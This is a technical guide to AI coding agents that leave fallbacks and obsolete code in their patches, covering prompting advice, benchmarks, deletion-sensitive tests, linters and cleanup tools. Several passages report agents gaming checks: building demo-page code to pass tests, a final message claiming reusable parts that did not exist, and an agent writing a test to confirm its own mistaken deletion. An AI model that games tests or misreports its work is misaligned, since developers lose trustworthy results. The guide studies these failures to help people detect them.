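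An experiment may be just as short-lived, but developers must remove its fallbacks before trusting the result, because a fallback can silently replace the method being tested. Other leftover code can stay. Suppose the online shop runs a one-week trial of whether lower prices increase sales. An unused `read_price_file` would do no harm, but a `get_price` that sometimes returns last year's price would ruin the trial. The function should raise an error instead, and the shop should exclude the affected sales from the results.

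In a long-lived product, the first priority is a test suite that keeps the tests from every earlier task and runs after each agent change. If one of those tests fails, the agent should repair the failure before starting anything new. The next priority is removing fallbacks and guards that nobody asked for, along with old code the task was meant to replace. The best time to do this is before the merge, while someone still knows what the change was for.

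Duplicates and overgrown functions come last. They are most worth cleaning up where the team expects more changes, especially changes that span several modules, because clean code saved the agent the most work there. A complicated function that nobody plans to change can wait, even if it scores very badly.

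## Telling the agent not to write fallbacks

The easiest way to reduce leftover code is to ask the agent not to produce it. A developer can do this in the request or in an instruction file, which the harness adds to the model's input in every session. These files are named `AGENTS.md` for Codex and `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, Codex collects these files from the user's own settings folder and from every folder on the path from the top of the repository to the one where the agent is working. It places them before the user's request, and where two files disagree, the one from the deeper folder takes precedence. If the online shop kept its pricing rules in `pricing/AGENTS.md`, an agent working from the top folder would not get them automatically.

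### What the makers advise

The same guide contains a full prompt for coding agents, which OpenAI tuned on its own tests. The prompt forbids broad `try`/`catch` blocks, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", which make a failure look like a success. Under the prompt, the agent should also let errors surface, log the problem before returning early on invalid input, fix root causes, and look for an existing function before writing a new one. The agent's `get_price` breaks two of these rules, because `except Exception` is a broad catch and `0.0` is a silent default.

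Anthropic's guidance for Opus 4.5 told the model not to write error handling for impossible cases. It also told the model to avoid backwards-compatibility shims when it could just change the code. These shims are pieces of code that keep an old way of using a program working.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* repeats both rules for a newer model and extends the second to feature flags, which switch between old and new behaviour. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, keeps the rule about impossible cases but not the one about shims. It links overengineering only to Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and tells readers to retest advice about a named model before using it on another. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* has no rule on fallbacks, but it warns that the model may widen a task and suggests telling it to deliver what the user asked for "at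 the scope intended".

OpenAI's advice has changed more. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* contains no rule on fallbacks at all.

These prompts are evidence against Goedecke's suspicion in 2025 that the agents' makers might be asking for fallbacks in hidden instructions. The Codex prompt forbids fallbacks, and Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, which captured the instructions that Claude Code sends, found "don't add error handling" among the rules for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Goedecke's agents may have used different prompts.

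### When a small change should include a deletion

Much of this advice is meant to keep patches small, because agents sometimes reorganise code that nobody asked them to touch. The Opus 4.5 guidance allows only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary", and the Fable 5 guide adds that a bug fix doesn't need surrounding cleanup.

The rules can also lead an agent to keep leftover code. Suppose the shop's whole request is "Make `get_price` use the price service". The request doesn't mention deleting `read_price_file`, and the new version works whether or not the old function is there. An agent that applies the rules literally will leave the old function in place.

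The Codex prompt could have a similar effect. It tells the agent to preserve intended behaviour and to "gate or flag intentional changes". "Flag" may only mean that the agent should mention the change. But an agent could also put the price service behind a setting and keep the file reader as the other option, which the Fable 5 guide advises against. A team that copies both passages into one file may give its agent contradictory instructions. Neither passage explicitly tells the agent to delete the code it replaces.

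Another rule in the Codex prompt forbids the agent from reverting existing changes that it did not make, because they belong to the user. If an earlier agent's abandoned attempt is still uncommitted, a new agent cannot distinguish it from the user's own work and may leave it in place. Developers can avoid this by discarding failed attempts before they start again.

Telling the agent to clean up any dead code it finds would go too far the other way. Agents already delete too much at times, as Karpathy complained and the CanItDelete results confirmed. The instruction should cover only what the agent's own change makes obsolete:

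```text
Delete the code that your change replaces, along with any helper, import,
setting or test that only the old code used. Search for other uses first.
Leave everything else alone. If other code looks unused, list it in your
final message.
```

To apply this, the agent can check whether its change removed the last use of a piece of code. Only `get_price` called `read_price_file`, so the agent should delete `read_price_file`. If the shop also has a `format_price` function that nothing called before the task, the agent should report it and leave it there. A text search finds most uses, but it can miss code that the program reaches through a configuration file.

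The check fails if the agent has already decided to keep the file as a fallback, because `read_price_file` still has a caller and so doesn't look obsolete. Someone has to tell the agent whether the price service replaces the file or only takes priority over it.

### What instructions changed on SlopCodeBench

Orlanski and colleagues tested two prompts about code quality against the standard prompt. The anti-slop prompt asks for clean code without oversized functions and lists habits to minimise, such as unusual defensive checks, variables used only once, trivial wrappers and long chains of `if` and `else`. The plan-first prompt lists the same habits and also tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and covers every edge case, and then refactor (restructure the code without changing what it does).

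The table gives the results for the three models that ran with all three prompts. Lower scores are better for both erosion (overcomplicated functions) and verbosity (wasteful or duplicated lines).

| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
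| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt made the code much tidier. It more than halved GPT-5.5's erosion, to well below the human repositories' average of 0.34, and brought its verbosity close to the human average of 0.19. Plan-first also helped every model, but less than the anti-slop prompt did.

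But GPT-5.5 fully solved fewer checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, 18 of 196 instead of 29. Its average cost per checkpoint rose from $1.51 to $1.68, so each solved checkpoint cost about $18 instead of about $10. Part of the drop in solved checkpoints comes from the benchmark's strict scoring, in which one early mistake can spoil every later checkpoint. When the researchers counted only the tests for each checkpoint's new features, GPT-5.5's success rate fell less, from 28.1% to 24.0%.

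The other models lost little or nothing with the anti-slop prompt. GPT-5.3 Codex solved the same number of checkpoints, GPT-5.4 solved three fewer, and a weaker model, MiniMax M2.7, solved one more. The researchers list only one run for each combination, so chance could explain part of GPT-5.5's loss. The prompt could also have discouraged checks needed to pass the hidden tests, some of which require the program to report an error. The published results don't break down the failures in a way that would show the cause.

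With the plan-first prompt, all three models passed the core tests, which cover what the specification explicitly describes, slightly more often than with the standard prompt, but they fully solved fewer checkpoints. Across the three models, the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

Neither prompt reliably stopped the code from getting worse as the programs grew. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the only case where quality improved from the first checkpoint to the last. On average, the scores still worsened by 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. At that rate, GPT-5.5's verbosity with the anti-slop prompt (0.21) would reach its average without the prompt (0.32) after about eight more checkpoints.

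The wording of the anti-slop prompt may be part of the problem. From the second checkpoint on, it tells the agent to focus only on adding the new features, and it contains no instruction to remove old code. A general request to improve the code isn't enough either, since quality still declined with plan-first, which does include a request to refactor.

The experiment also can't show how well instructions prevent fallbacks specifically. The prompts ban many habits at once, and several of those habits, such as writing oversized functions, are close to what the scores measure. An agent could lower both scores and still write code that returns `0.0` when a price lookup fails.

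These results fit Karpathy's complaint that simple instructions in `CLAUDE.md` had not stopped the bad habits. The instructions may have made the habits less common without eliminating them, as the anti-slop prompt did. In CanItDelete, where every request was already for a deletion, forbidding guards and fallbacks also hardly helped. Clear limits have worked better on unnecessary actions, which became much rarer when Luo and colleagues told agents how much checking to do.

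### How many rules to write

Adding a rule after every bad patch makes the instruction file longer, which can make an agent perform worse and cost more to run. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that in a sample of internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts (the standing instructions that come before any user request) raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these figures directional. It recommends stating each instruction once and keeping style rules only if they meet a product requirement or correct a problem that the team has measured.

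Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Product Compass found a similar cut for Opus 4.8, from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature turned off. Developers therefore can't assume that Claude Code still tells the stronger models to avoid needless error handling.

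Anthropic doesn't say whether its evaluations check for leftover code. If they only run tests, they would not detect an increase in fallbacks. Under one of the new rules, the model should write code that reads like the code around it. That is good advice in a tidy repository, but in one full of fallbacks it could lead the model to add more.

Contradictory rules are riskier than a missing rule. Anthropic found requests in its own use of Claude Code where the system prompt, instruction files and user gave conflicting instructions, for example about whether to write comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but this took effort. GPT-6 Astra follows instruction files more closely than earlier OpenAI models, and unclear or conflicting guidance may make it stop early. OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files for instructions that could affect the model's behaviour.

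The most useful lines in an instruction file state facts that the agent can't get from the code. Anthropic advises keeping `CLAUDE.md` short and using most of it for a codebase's "gotchas", the local facts that could lead a newcomer to make mistakes. The shop's file, for example, should say that nobody updates `prices.csv` any more. It should also say what follows from that fact, because evidence alone often didn't stop the agents tested on ParanoiaEval from adding guards.

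### An instruction file for `get_price`

The shop could give its agent this file:

```markdown
# Price lookups

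## Errors
- `get_price` returns a current price or raises an error. Never return 0.0,
  `None` or an old price: the checkout page would charge it.
- Let every error from `price_service` reach the caller, including timeouts.
  The library already retries failed calls, and the checkout page can show
  that a price is unavailable.

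## Retiring prices.csv (delete this part after the merge)
- `price_service` replaces `prices.csv` completely. Do not keep the file as
  a backup.
- Delete `read_price_file`, its `csv` import, `prices.csv`, the scheduled job
  that writes the file, and any tests that cover only these.
- Search for other uses first. If you find one, stop and report it.
- Leave all other code alone. If something else looks unused, list it in
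  your final message.
```

The part on errors describes what the function should do, because a bare "no fallbacks" would leave the agent to guess what should happen when the service fails. The file also gives reasons, because models can apply a reason to cases that the rule doesn't mention. For example, an agent that knows the checkout page charges whatever number it receives also has a reason to reject a default of `0.01`. Anthropic says that Fable 5 tends to perform better when it knows the intent behind a request.

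The second part settles whether the agent must still support the old file. If the shop wanted a backup for the first month, those lines would change:

```markdown
- Keep `prices.csv` as a backup until 31 January. Use it only when
  `price_service` times out. Log each use and mark the price as old.
- Keep `read_price_file` and the job that writes `prices.csv` until then.
```

The shop would also have to change the rules on errors, which forbid using old prices and send timeouts to the caller. Otherwise the file would contradict itself.

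Instructions for a single change often belong in the request, because there they stop applying when the task ends. If they stay in the file, an agent could still follow them six months later and delete a `csv` import that a developer added for a sales report.

A team can test whether the file works before relying on it. OpenAI suggests removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests. The team could pick ten past changes that should have removed old code and have the agent repeat each one several times, with and without the file. The team should count how often the old code remains and also how often the change fails its tests, because GPT-5.5 wrote tidier code with the anti-slop prompt but solved fewer checkpoints.

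## Writing checks that fail when old code remains

Agents don't always follow an instruction to delete old code, and the test suite can still pass when they leave it in place. A check that fails while the old code remains exposes the omission so the agent can fix it before it stops.

Ordinary tests rarely fail when old code remains, because they compare results, and the old code in `product_name` and `get_price` doesn't change any result that the shop's tests check.

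Old code may also have its own tests. If the shop had written a test for `read_price_file`, it would still pass after the move to the price service, and an agent could take the test as a sign that the function is still needed. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark of how agents update tests, found that agents can repair tests that a change breaks but miss tests that it makes outdated, because an outdated test that still passes produces no failure for them to notice. In one run, Codex stopped once all the tests passed and covered enough of the code.

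### Removal checks on 34 SWE-bench tasks

A deletion-sensitive check is a test that fails if a named piece of old code is still present. Ebrahimi and colleagues added one to each of 34 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had four models attempt every task.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also passed the deletion-sensitive check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 34 | 14 of 34 |
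| GLM-5.2 | 26 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 of 34 | 10 of 34 |
| All four | 86 of 136 (63.2%) | 57 of 136 (41.9%) |

Both columns cover the same patches, so the whole drop comes from the stricter check. Of the 86 patches that passed the original tests, 29 (33.7%) kept the old code. Each model passed six to eight fewer tasks under the stricter check, and that difference between models is too small to rank them.

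The researchers started with 69 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the lines the developer changed, and analysed 65 of them. They grouped the deleted lines into units, such as a condition, a call or a whole function, and used a scoring rule to pick the most important unit in each task. Removing a complete block of control flow scored highly, while removing only an import lost points. Two tasks contained no meaningful deletion. In 24 others, an existing test already covered the chosen code. For five more, the researchers found no stable way to tell the old version from the new one. That left 34 tasks.

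Each check searches the source file's text for the old lines without running the project. If the developer's patch removed every copy of those lines from the file, the check searches the whole file. Otherwise, it searches only the function or class that contained the deleted lines. The researchers kept a check only if it failed on the original code and passed on the developer's version. They discarded checks that crashed or didn't run.

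The share in ordinary work may be much lower than 33.7%, because the researchers chose tasks with a lot of deletion and dropped those where a test already covered the code. The models also failed for not deleting code, even though the issues didn't list deletion as a requirement.

A patch can also keep the old code and still be correct, as Ebrahimi's group acknowledges. Suppose a developer fixes a bug by removing a cache, and a model fixes it by clearing the cache at the right moment. Both fixes work, but the model's fails a check based on the developer's patch. Some of the 29 patches may therefore be correct. This is less of a problem for a team writing a check for its own change, because the team can decide beforehand whether the old code has to go.

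### Testing structure as well as behaviour

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, paired ordinary tests with hidden checks of how the agent organised its code. They built 21 small C++ projects and tried 23 configurations on them, some with agent tools and some with only a model. The instructions described the required behaviour but didn't mention code structure.

In one project, the model has to make a function named `add` support four types of number over three steps. In C++, one template can handle all four. According to the paper's text, 17 of the 23 configurations instead wrote a separate copy for each type, though its table of results shows only 13 failing for this reason. The copies gave correct sums, so the ordinary tests passed. Each copy is a single line, so the harm here is slight, but the same habit does more harm with longer functions.

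The paper reports that 64 of 483 results across the whole benchmark (13.3%) passed the ordinary tests but failed the structural check. The counts in its table add up to only 32 (6.6%). Either way, the ordinary tests accepted some code that the researchers set out to reject.

Structural checks can also reject good code. In another project, the program already has code for reading and validating filters. The task is to accept a shorter form, such as `status=open, priority=3`. The check looks for signs that the model wrote a second parser, including any use of `std::stoi`, a standard function that turns text into a number, so it could reject a sound solution that uses the function for something else. The researchers say that such text searches work only as part of a project designed around them and can't measure maintainability on their own. To reduce false alarms, they tested each structural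 check on good solutions, typical shortcuts and near misses.

### When the agent can run the checks

An agent that can run a check may do what the check measures and neglect the rest of the task. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a React data table as a reusable library for Angular, another web framework. A library does nothing by itself, so the 222 tests operated a demo page that was supposed to use it.

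The researchers ran the agent nine times each with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. For each model, the agent had no access to the tests in three runs. In the other six, it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code.

Without the tests, the agent built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With them, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221. But in seven of those 11 (five GPT-5.5 runs and two Claude runs), the agent put some of the table's behaviour, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demo page, and the library's version was missing or unused. One of the GPT-5.5 runs produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, although the agent's final message listed reusable parts. In the twelfth run, the agent never used the tests and built a real library that passed 161.

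To confirm that library code was unused, the researchers replaced it with code that does nothing and reran the tests. When they did this to the column-resizing code from one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a library from a Claude run broke 12 of the 29. Any developer can use this method. If replacing the body of `read_price_file` with an error breaks no test, either nothing uses the function or no test reaches it.

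The experiment covered one task and two models, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The instructions may affect how often it occurs. When they described the tests as a development aid and not the goal, the problem appeared in none of Claude's three runs and two of GPT-5.5's three. Under looser instructions, it appeared in two of Claude's three runs and all three of GPT-5.5's.

An agent can also pass a deletion-sensitive check without deleting the old code. If it knows only that the text `read_price_file` must not appear, it can rename the function. The developer should therefore explain in the request what to remove and why, and use the check to confirm the removal.

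Letting the agent write the check is also risky. In one *RepoClean* task, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed, then wrote a test confirming that the method was gone. That test passed, but an existing test that called the method failed. Someone who understands the change should decide what the check forbids, and the full test suite should run alongside it. In 115 RepoClean runs, agents broke at least one previously passing test file. In 72 of those runs, they also fixed a test file that had been failing, so progress on the cleanup didn't show that the rest of the program still worked.

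### Two tests for `get_price`

The online shop's examples need different checks. The table's middle column shows the case where `get_price` is correct but an uncalled `read_price_file` remains above it.

| Check | Agent's `get_price` | Uncalled `read_price_file` | Agent's `product_name` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that makes the service fail | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Search for the old source text | Caught | Caught | Caught |
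| Lint rule against broad catches | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Dead-code detector | Missed | Caught | Missed |

If `get_price` is in a file named `prices.py`, the shop can write the first two checks like this:

```python
from pathlib import Path

import price_service
import prices
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("error", [TimeoutError, PermissionError, ValueError])
def test_service_error_reaches_caller(monkeypatch, error):
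    def fail(sku):
        raise error("price service failed")

    monkeypatch.setattr(price_service, "fetch", fail)
    with pytest.raises(error):
        prices.get_price("MUG-017")

def test_price_file_is_gone():
    source = Path(prices.__file__).read_text()
    assert "read_price_file" not in source
    assert "prices.csv" not in source
```

The first test replaces the service with one that always fails and checks that the error reaches the caller. It covers a timeout, a refused login and an invalid value. The agent's version returns a number each time, so the test fails. The test would still fail if the agent renamed the file reader or changed the default from `0.0` to `0.01`, because it checks only what the function does.

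The test can still miss a handler for an error that isn't on the list, such as `except ConnectionError: return 0.0`. It could also reject a good patch that turns every failure into the shop's own `PriceUnavailable` error, in which case the developer should change the expected error. The shop should keep the test because it describes how `get_price` should always behave.

The second test, the deletion-sensitive check, finds an uncalled `read_price_file`, which the first test can't, but it is brittle. It would fail on a comment that says the service replaced `prices.csv`, and it would pass a renamed function that gets the file's name from a settings file. It also checks only one file, so it would miss the scheduled job that writes `prices.csv`.

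Before giving the task to an agent, a developer should run both tests on the existing code and confirm that both fail for the intended reason. Trying a close variant of the old code, such as the renamed function, also helps show what the text search misses. After the change is merged, the shop can delete the second test. Otherwise the test becomes leftover code and could block a later change that legitimately uses one of those names.

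A text search for `sku.split("-")[0]` would find the old line in `product_name`, but writing a test for every line like it would take longer than reading the patch. These checks are most useful when a change retires something with a name, such as a function, a setting or a file.

### Lint rules against broad catches

The tests for `get_price` work because someone knew what to look for. A linter applies the same rules to every patch, including patches where nobody expected a fallback.

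Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)* describes a rule in Ruff, the company's Python linter. It flags handlers that catch every error, such as those in the agent's `get_price`, but not handlers that raise the error again or log it in full, so it accepts this version:

```python
def get_price(sku):
    try:
        return price_service.fetch(sku)
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("price service failed")
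        return 0.0
```

The log now records the failure, but the checkout page still charges nothing. The rule also accepts a handler that names one type of error and then returns `0.0`. An agent can pass the lint check with either change, so the shop still needs the test that makes the service fail.

Pylint's *bare-except / W0702* is narrower and flags only an `except:` with no error type. The recommended form for code that should catch every program error is `except Exception`, which is what the agent already wrote. A project that uses only this rule would get no warning about `get_price`.

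An old codebase may contain hundreds of broad catches, some of them justified. A team can start by applying the rule only to files that a patch changes and asking for a written reason wherever someone turns it off.

### What dead-code detectors miss

Vulture, a dead-code detector for Python, reports names that a program defines but never uses. It finds nothing in the agent's `get_price`, because the fallback still calls `read_price_file`. If a developer removes the fallback but forgets `read_price_file`, Vulture reports that function. Deleting the function leaves the `csv` import unused, which Vulture reports on the next run. Vulture's documentation recommends running it again after each deletion for this reason.

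Vulture assigns 100% confidence to findings of unreachable code and unused function arguments, 90% to unused imports, and 60% to unused functions. A team that blocks merges only on findings with 100% confidence would miss both `read_price_file` and the import.

The value for functions is low because Python programs can use reflection to look up a function by a name that exists only while the program runs. Vulture's documentation includes a program that calls a method named `greet` this way, and Vulture wrongly reports the method as unused. Developers can list such exceptions in a separate file. Vulture can also miss unused code because it compares names without checking where they belong. It would not report an unused `read_price_file` if another file used the same name for something else.

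Go's detector, `deadcode`, is more cautious. It starts at a program's entry point and follows every call the program might make. Go's *Finding unreachable functions with deadcode* (2023) explains that the tool has to approximate calls whose target is determined at run time. For calls through reflection, it treats every method of a large group of types as reachable. This keeps it from reporting methods that the program needs, but it can also miss dead ones.

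Tests can hide dead code too. If the shop's old test still calls `read_price_file`, a detector that scans the tests will count the function as used. Knip, a detector for JavaScript and TypeScript, normally includes tests. Smashing Magazine's *Knip* (2023) points out that if only tests import a piece of code, developers can delete both the code and its tests. Knip's *Production Mode* finds such code by leaving test files out of the analysis. Developers can get a similar result from Vulture by running it on the application without its tests. Go's `deadcode` includes tests only if developers set its `-test` option.

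A detector's report is a list of places to look. Comparing the reports from before and after an agent's change is more useful than reading one full report, because any new entry is probably code that the change made obsolete. The agent should search for indirect uses of that code and delete it if there are none.

### Counting how often a fallback runs

Vulture's documentation says that coverage tools, which record the lines that run, find unused code more reliably than Vulture does, provided that every branch of the code runs. But test coverage is weak evidence that a fallback is needed. An agent can write a test that makes the service fail and checks that the code returns the old price from the file. The fallback then counts as covered, even if no customer ever needs it.

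A counter in the live program gives better evidence. Suppose the shop has decided to keep `prices.csv` as a backup for timeouts until 31 January:

```python
def get_price(sku):
    try:
        return Price(price_service.fetch(sku), old=False)
    except TimeoutError:
        metrics.increment("price_file_fallback")
        return Price(read_price_file(sku), old=True)
```

`metrics.increment` adds one to a named count in the shop's monitoring system, and `Price` records whether the value is old. The shop should test the counter by making the mock service time out, because a broken counter also shows zero.

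If the count rises every day, the backup is hiding a fault, and the shop should find out why the service is timing out. If the count stays at zero, the backup may be unnecessary, or the service may not have had an outage yet. Suppose outages happen at random, once every six months on average. The chance of having none in a given month is about 85% (e^(−1/6)), so a month without any uses is weak evidence that the backup is unnecessary. The chance of having no outages falls to about 5% over 18 months.

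Waiting that long is rarely sensible, so the shop should also consider what would happen without the backup. If the checkout page can already show that a price is unavailable, a short outage may cost a few sales, while the backup could charge customers the wrong price. That favours removing the backup on the planned date, even if it has run a few times. If lost sales would cost more than wrong prices, the shop could keep the backup and regularly test it by triggering a timeout.

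A removal date is easy to forget, so the shop can add a test that fails once it has passed:

```python
from datetime import date

def test_price_file_backup_has_not_expired():
    assert date.today() <= date(2027, 1, 31), "Remove the prices.csv backup"
```

On 1 February, this test will fail for everyone, including developers working on something unrelated. A team that finds this too disruptive can have a scheduled job open a removal task instead.

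Counters are less useful for old code that runs during normal operation. The count for the unnecessary old line in `product_name` would rise with each mug the shop sold, making the line look necessary. To find out whether such a line is needed, a developer has to remove it and check whether the results stay the same.

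## Running a cleanup pass

A cleanup pass is a separate step, done after the code works, only to remove or simplify code without changing what the program does. A developer or an agent removes parts of the change and runs the tests after each removal. A check for `read_price_file` helps only if somebody expected that function to be left behind, but a cleanup pass can also find leftover code that nobody thought to check for.

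### Remove, test, then keep or restore

The pass starts from a version that passes every test:

1. Commit that version, including any new files the agent created.
2. Remove one group of lines that serve the same purpose, such as a fallback and the functions that only it uses.
3. Run the full test suite. Keep the removal if the tests pass, and restore the lines if they don't.
4. When no other whole group can go, repeat with smaller ones, such as single functions, blocks or lines.
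5. Commit the cleanup separately.

In the shop's repository, the commands could look like this:

```bash
git add -A
git commit -m "Look up prices in the price service"

# Remove one group of lines, then run the next line. Repeat for each group.
if pytest; then git add -u; else git restore .; fi

git commit -m "Remove leftover code"
```

Developers can stage each accepted removal with `git add -u`. If a later attempt fails, `git restore .` undoes only the changes made since the last staging, so code they have already removed doesn't come back. If they commit the cleanup separately from the original change, a reviewer can read each one separately, and the team can revert the cleanup alone if it causes trouble later.

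Removing whole groups first is faster and can be safer. In the agent's `get_price`, the group is everything that leads to the old prices: both error handlers, `read_price_file` and the `csv` import. Removing them all leaves the developer's version, and the shop's tests still pass. If the shop removes only `read_price_file`, the tests also pass, because their mock service never fails. But when the real service fails, `get_price` calls a function that no longer exists. The inner `except Exception` catches that error too, so the shop charges nothing where it would previously have charged an old price.

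### How TRIM searches an agent's edits

Mathai and colleagues automated this kind of search in TRIM. They measure CodeSlop in lines:

CodeSlop = length of the agent's patch − length of the shortest sufficient patch

The length of a patch is the number of lines it adds and deletes. The shortest sufficient patch is the shortest subset of the agent's changes that still solves the task, though a different fix might be shorter. For the Linux memory leak described earlier, the formula gives 21 − 3 = 18 lines.

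Finding the shortest sufficient patch by brute force means testing every combination of changes. The five blocks in the Linux patch have 32 combinations (2⁵), and a patch with 20 blocks has more than a million (2²⁰). TRIM needs far fewer tests because it uses the record of the agent's session. It groups the edits between two test runs into one edit sequence, which is usually one attempt at the repair.

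TRIM first tries to remove whole edit sequences, starting with the latest. It then groups the surviving edits by file and tries to remove each file's edits together. Finally, it tries to remove edits one at a time. It keeps a removal only if the patch gets shorter and still passes the tests the agent used.

The Linux agent made one edit in its first attempt, one in its second and three in its third. Under TRIM's rules, a single pass would go like this:

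| Level | TRIM tries to remove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit sequences | Third attempt | Stays, because the leak returns without it |
| Edit sequences | Second attempt | Goes |
| Edit sequences | First attempt | Goes |
| Files | All remaining edits, which are in one file | Stay |
| Single edits | Third edit of the third attempt | Goes |
| Single edits | Second edit of the third attempt | Goes |
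| Single edits | First edit of the third attempt | Stays |

The search takes seven test runs. A kernel test takes about half an hour, so the search would finish in about three and a half hours, while testing all 32 combinations would take about 16 hours.

Some edits can be removed only after others, such as a helper function whose only caller TRIM has just removed. TRIM can therefore repeat each level until it can remove nothing more. The resulting patch is one-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining edit makes the tests fail. However, a single pass produced the same patch in 96.4% of cases and used about 8% fewer test runs, so a developer working by hand can usually stop after one pass too.

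A developer who has no record of the session can prepare for such a search by telling the agent to commit each time it runs the tests. Each commit then holds the edits made since the previous test run, and the developer can try undoing them with `git revert`.

### How much TRIM removed

Mathai and colleagues tested TRIM mainly on Live-kBench, a benchmark of 534 recent Linux kernel bugs. On successful repairs by four agents, TRIM shortened the patches by an average of 17.9% (SWE-agent) to 32.9% (CrashFixer). Those averages exclude 140 of the 433 repairs, which consisted of a single edit and left TRIM nothing to remove. The shorter patches were about as good as the originals. A language model judged whether each repair was equivalent to the developer's, and the share of bugs with an equivalent repair changed by at most 1.1 percentage points for any agent.

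The researchers compared TRIM with delta debugging, an older method that removes subsets of the final patch and tests the rest, without using the order in which the agent made the edits. On CrashFixer's repairs, delta debugging removed 31.5% of the patch length and TRIM 32.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. But delta debugging needed about 5,200 test runs in total and TRIM about 2,600. For a single bug, delta debugging needed up to 43 runs, or more than 21 hours of kernel testing, while TRIM never needed more than 16. If a project's tests finish in seconds, this saving hardly matters, and delta debugging has the advantage of working without a session record.

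The results on SWE-bench Verified are more sobering. The researchers ran TRIM on 330 successful repairs that SWE-agent had made with Claude Sonnet 4, using only the tests that the agent itself had run. Three of the trimmed patches then failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the other 327, 237 didn't shrink at all. In the 90 that did, most of the removed lines were not part of the program:

| Kind of file | Share of removed lines |
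|---|---|
| Scratch scripts for reproducing the bug | 49.6% |
| Build and configuration files | 35.8% |
| Source code | 11.5% |
| Tests | 2.9% |
| Documentation | 0.2% |

TRIM cut the total length of the patches by 63.5%, but by only 20.0% in files that existed before the agent started. Developers can find forgotten scratch scripts without a search algorithm by looking through the list of new files. In some cases TRIM did more than remove such scripts, and 18 of the trimmed patches matched the developer's fix exactly.

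Newer agents may leave even less for TRIM to find. Goel and colleagues traced 3,987 unneeded blocks of code in their SWE-bench patches to the steps where the agents wrote them. Only 154 came from steps where the agent was exploring the code, reproducing the bug or trying out an idea. Scratch scripts and debugging statements almost never survived. The agents wrote 83% of the blocks as part of what they presented as the fix. That 83% could include failed fixes that stayed in the patch, so the finding doesn't rule out the leftovers that Mathai's group describes. But it suggests that cleaning up after debugging won't remove much unneeded code.

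Reverting to an earlier version doesn't help much either. Many agents kept editing after their own tests first passed, but when Goel's group reverted 3,031 patches to that point, the number of code blocks fell only from 7,419 to 7,269. Most of the excess was already there, so a cleanup pass has to go through the fix itself.

### Leftover code that a shorter patch keeps

A patch can contain no CodeSlop and still leave unnecessary old code behind. The agent's patch for `product_name` adds two lines, a condition and a new return statement. The fix needs both, so the patch's CodeSlop is zero. TRIM can only remove the agent's edits, so it can't remove the unnecessary old line.

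TRIM could even bring leftover code back, because deleted lines count toward a patch's length. Suppose the agent had correctly deleted `read_price_file` in a separate edit. TRIM would restore the function, because the shop's original tests pass with or without it and undoing the deletion makes the patch at least six lines shorter. Adding a test that fails if the function is still there would prevent this.

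A developer doing a manual pass should undo only the agent's additions and keep every deletion the task required. They also have to look for old code the agent should have deleted but didn't.

TRIM also can't split an edit. If the agent wrote all of `get_price` in one edit, TRIM would have to keep or remove the whole function, including the two handlers. Mathai and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower limit on how much of a patch could be removed. A developer can remove more by deleting a single handler or condition within an edit.

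### Asking an agent to shrink its patch

Asking an agent to make the patch smaller would be easier. Mathai's group tried this on the kernel repairs, using mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Flash. They gave the agent the final patch, the record of the original session, or both. It could run the same tests as TRIM and had up to six hours and $5.60 for each attempt. The ranges below cover repairs by the four original agents.

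| Method | Patch length removed | Invalid attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the final patch | 2.1–5.5% | 3.8–6.8% |
| Agent with the session record | 10.5–13.4% | 25.5–44.9% |
| Agent with both | 2.4–6.4% | 11.6–17.5% |
| TRIM | 17.9–32.9% | None |

The researchers treated an attempt as invalid, and counted it as removing nothing, if it brought the bug back, changed the wrong files, made the patch longer or went wrong in some other way. When the agent had only the session record, it removed the most code but also failed most often.

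TRIM has no invalid attempts because it never keeps a removal that fails the agent's tests. An agent that rewrites the patch can introduce new mistakes and may submit the result even if the bug has returned. A developer who asks an agent to shrink a patch should therefore have it only delete lines, and should run the tests independently before accepting the result.

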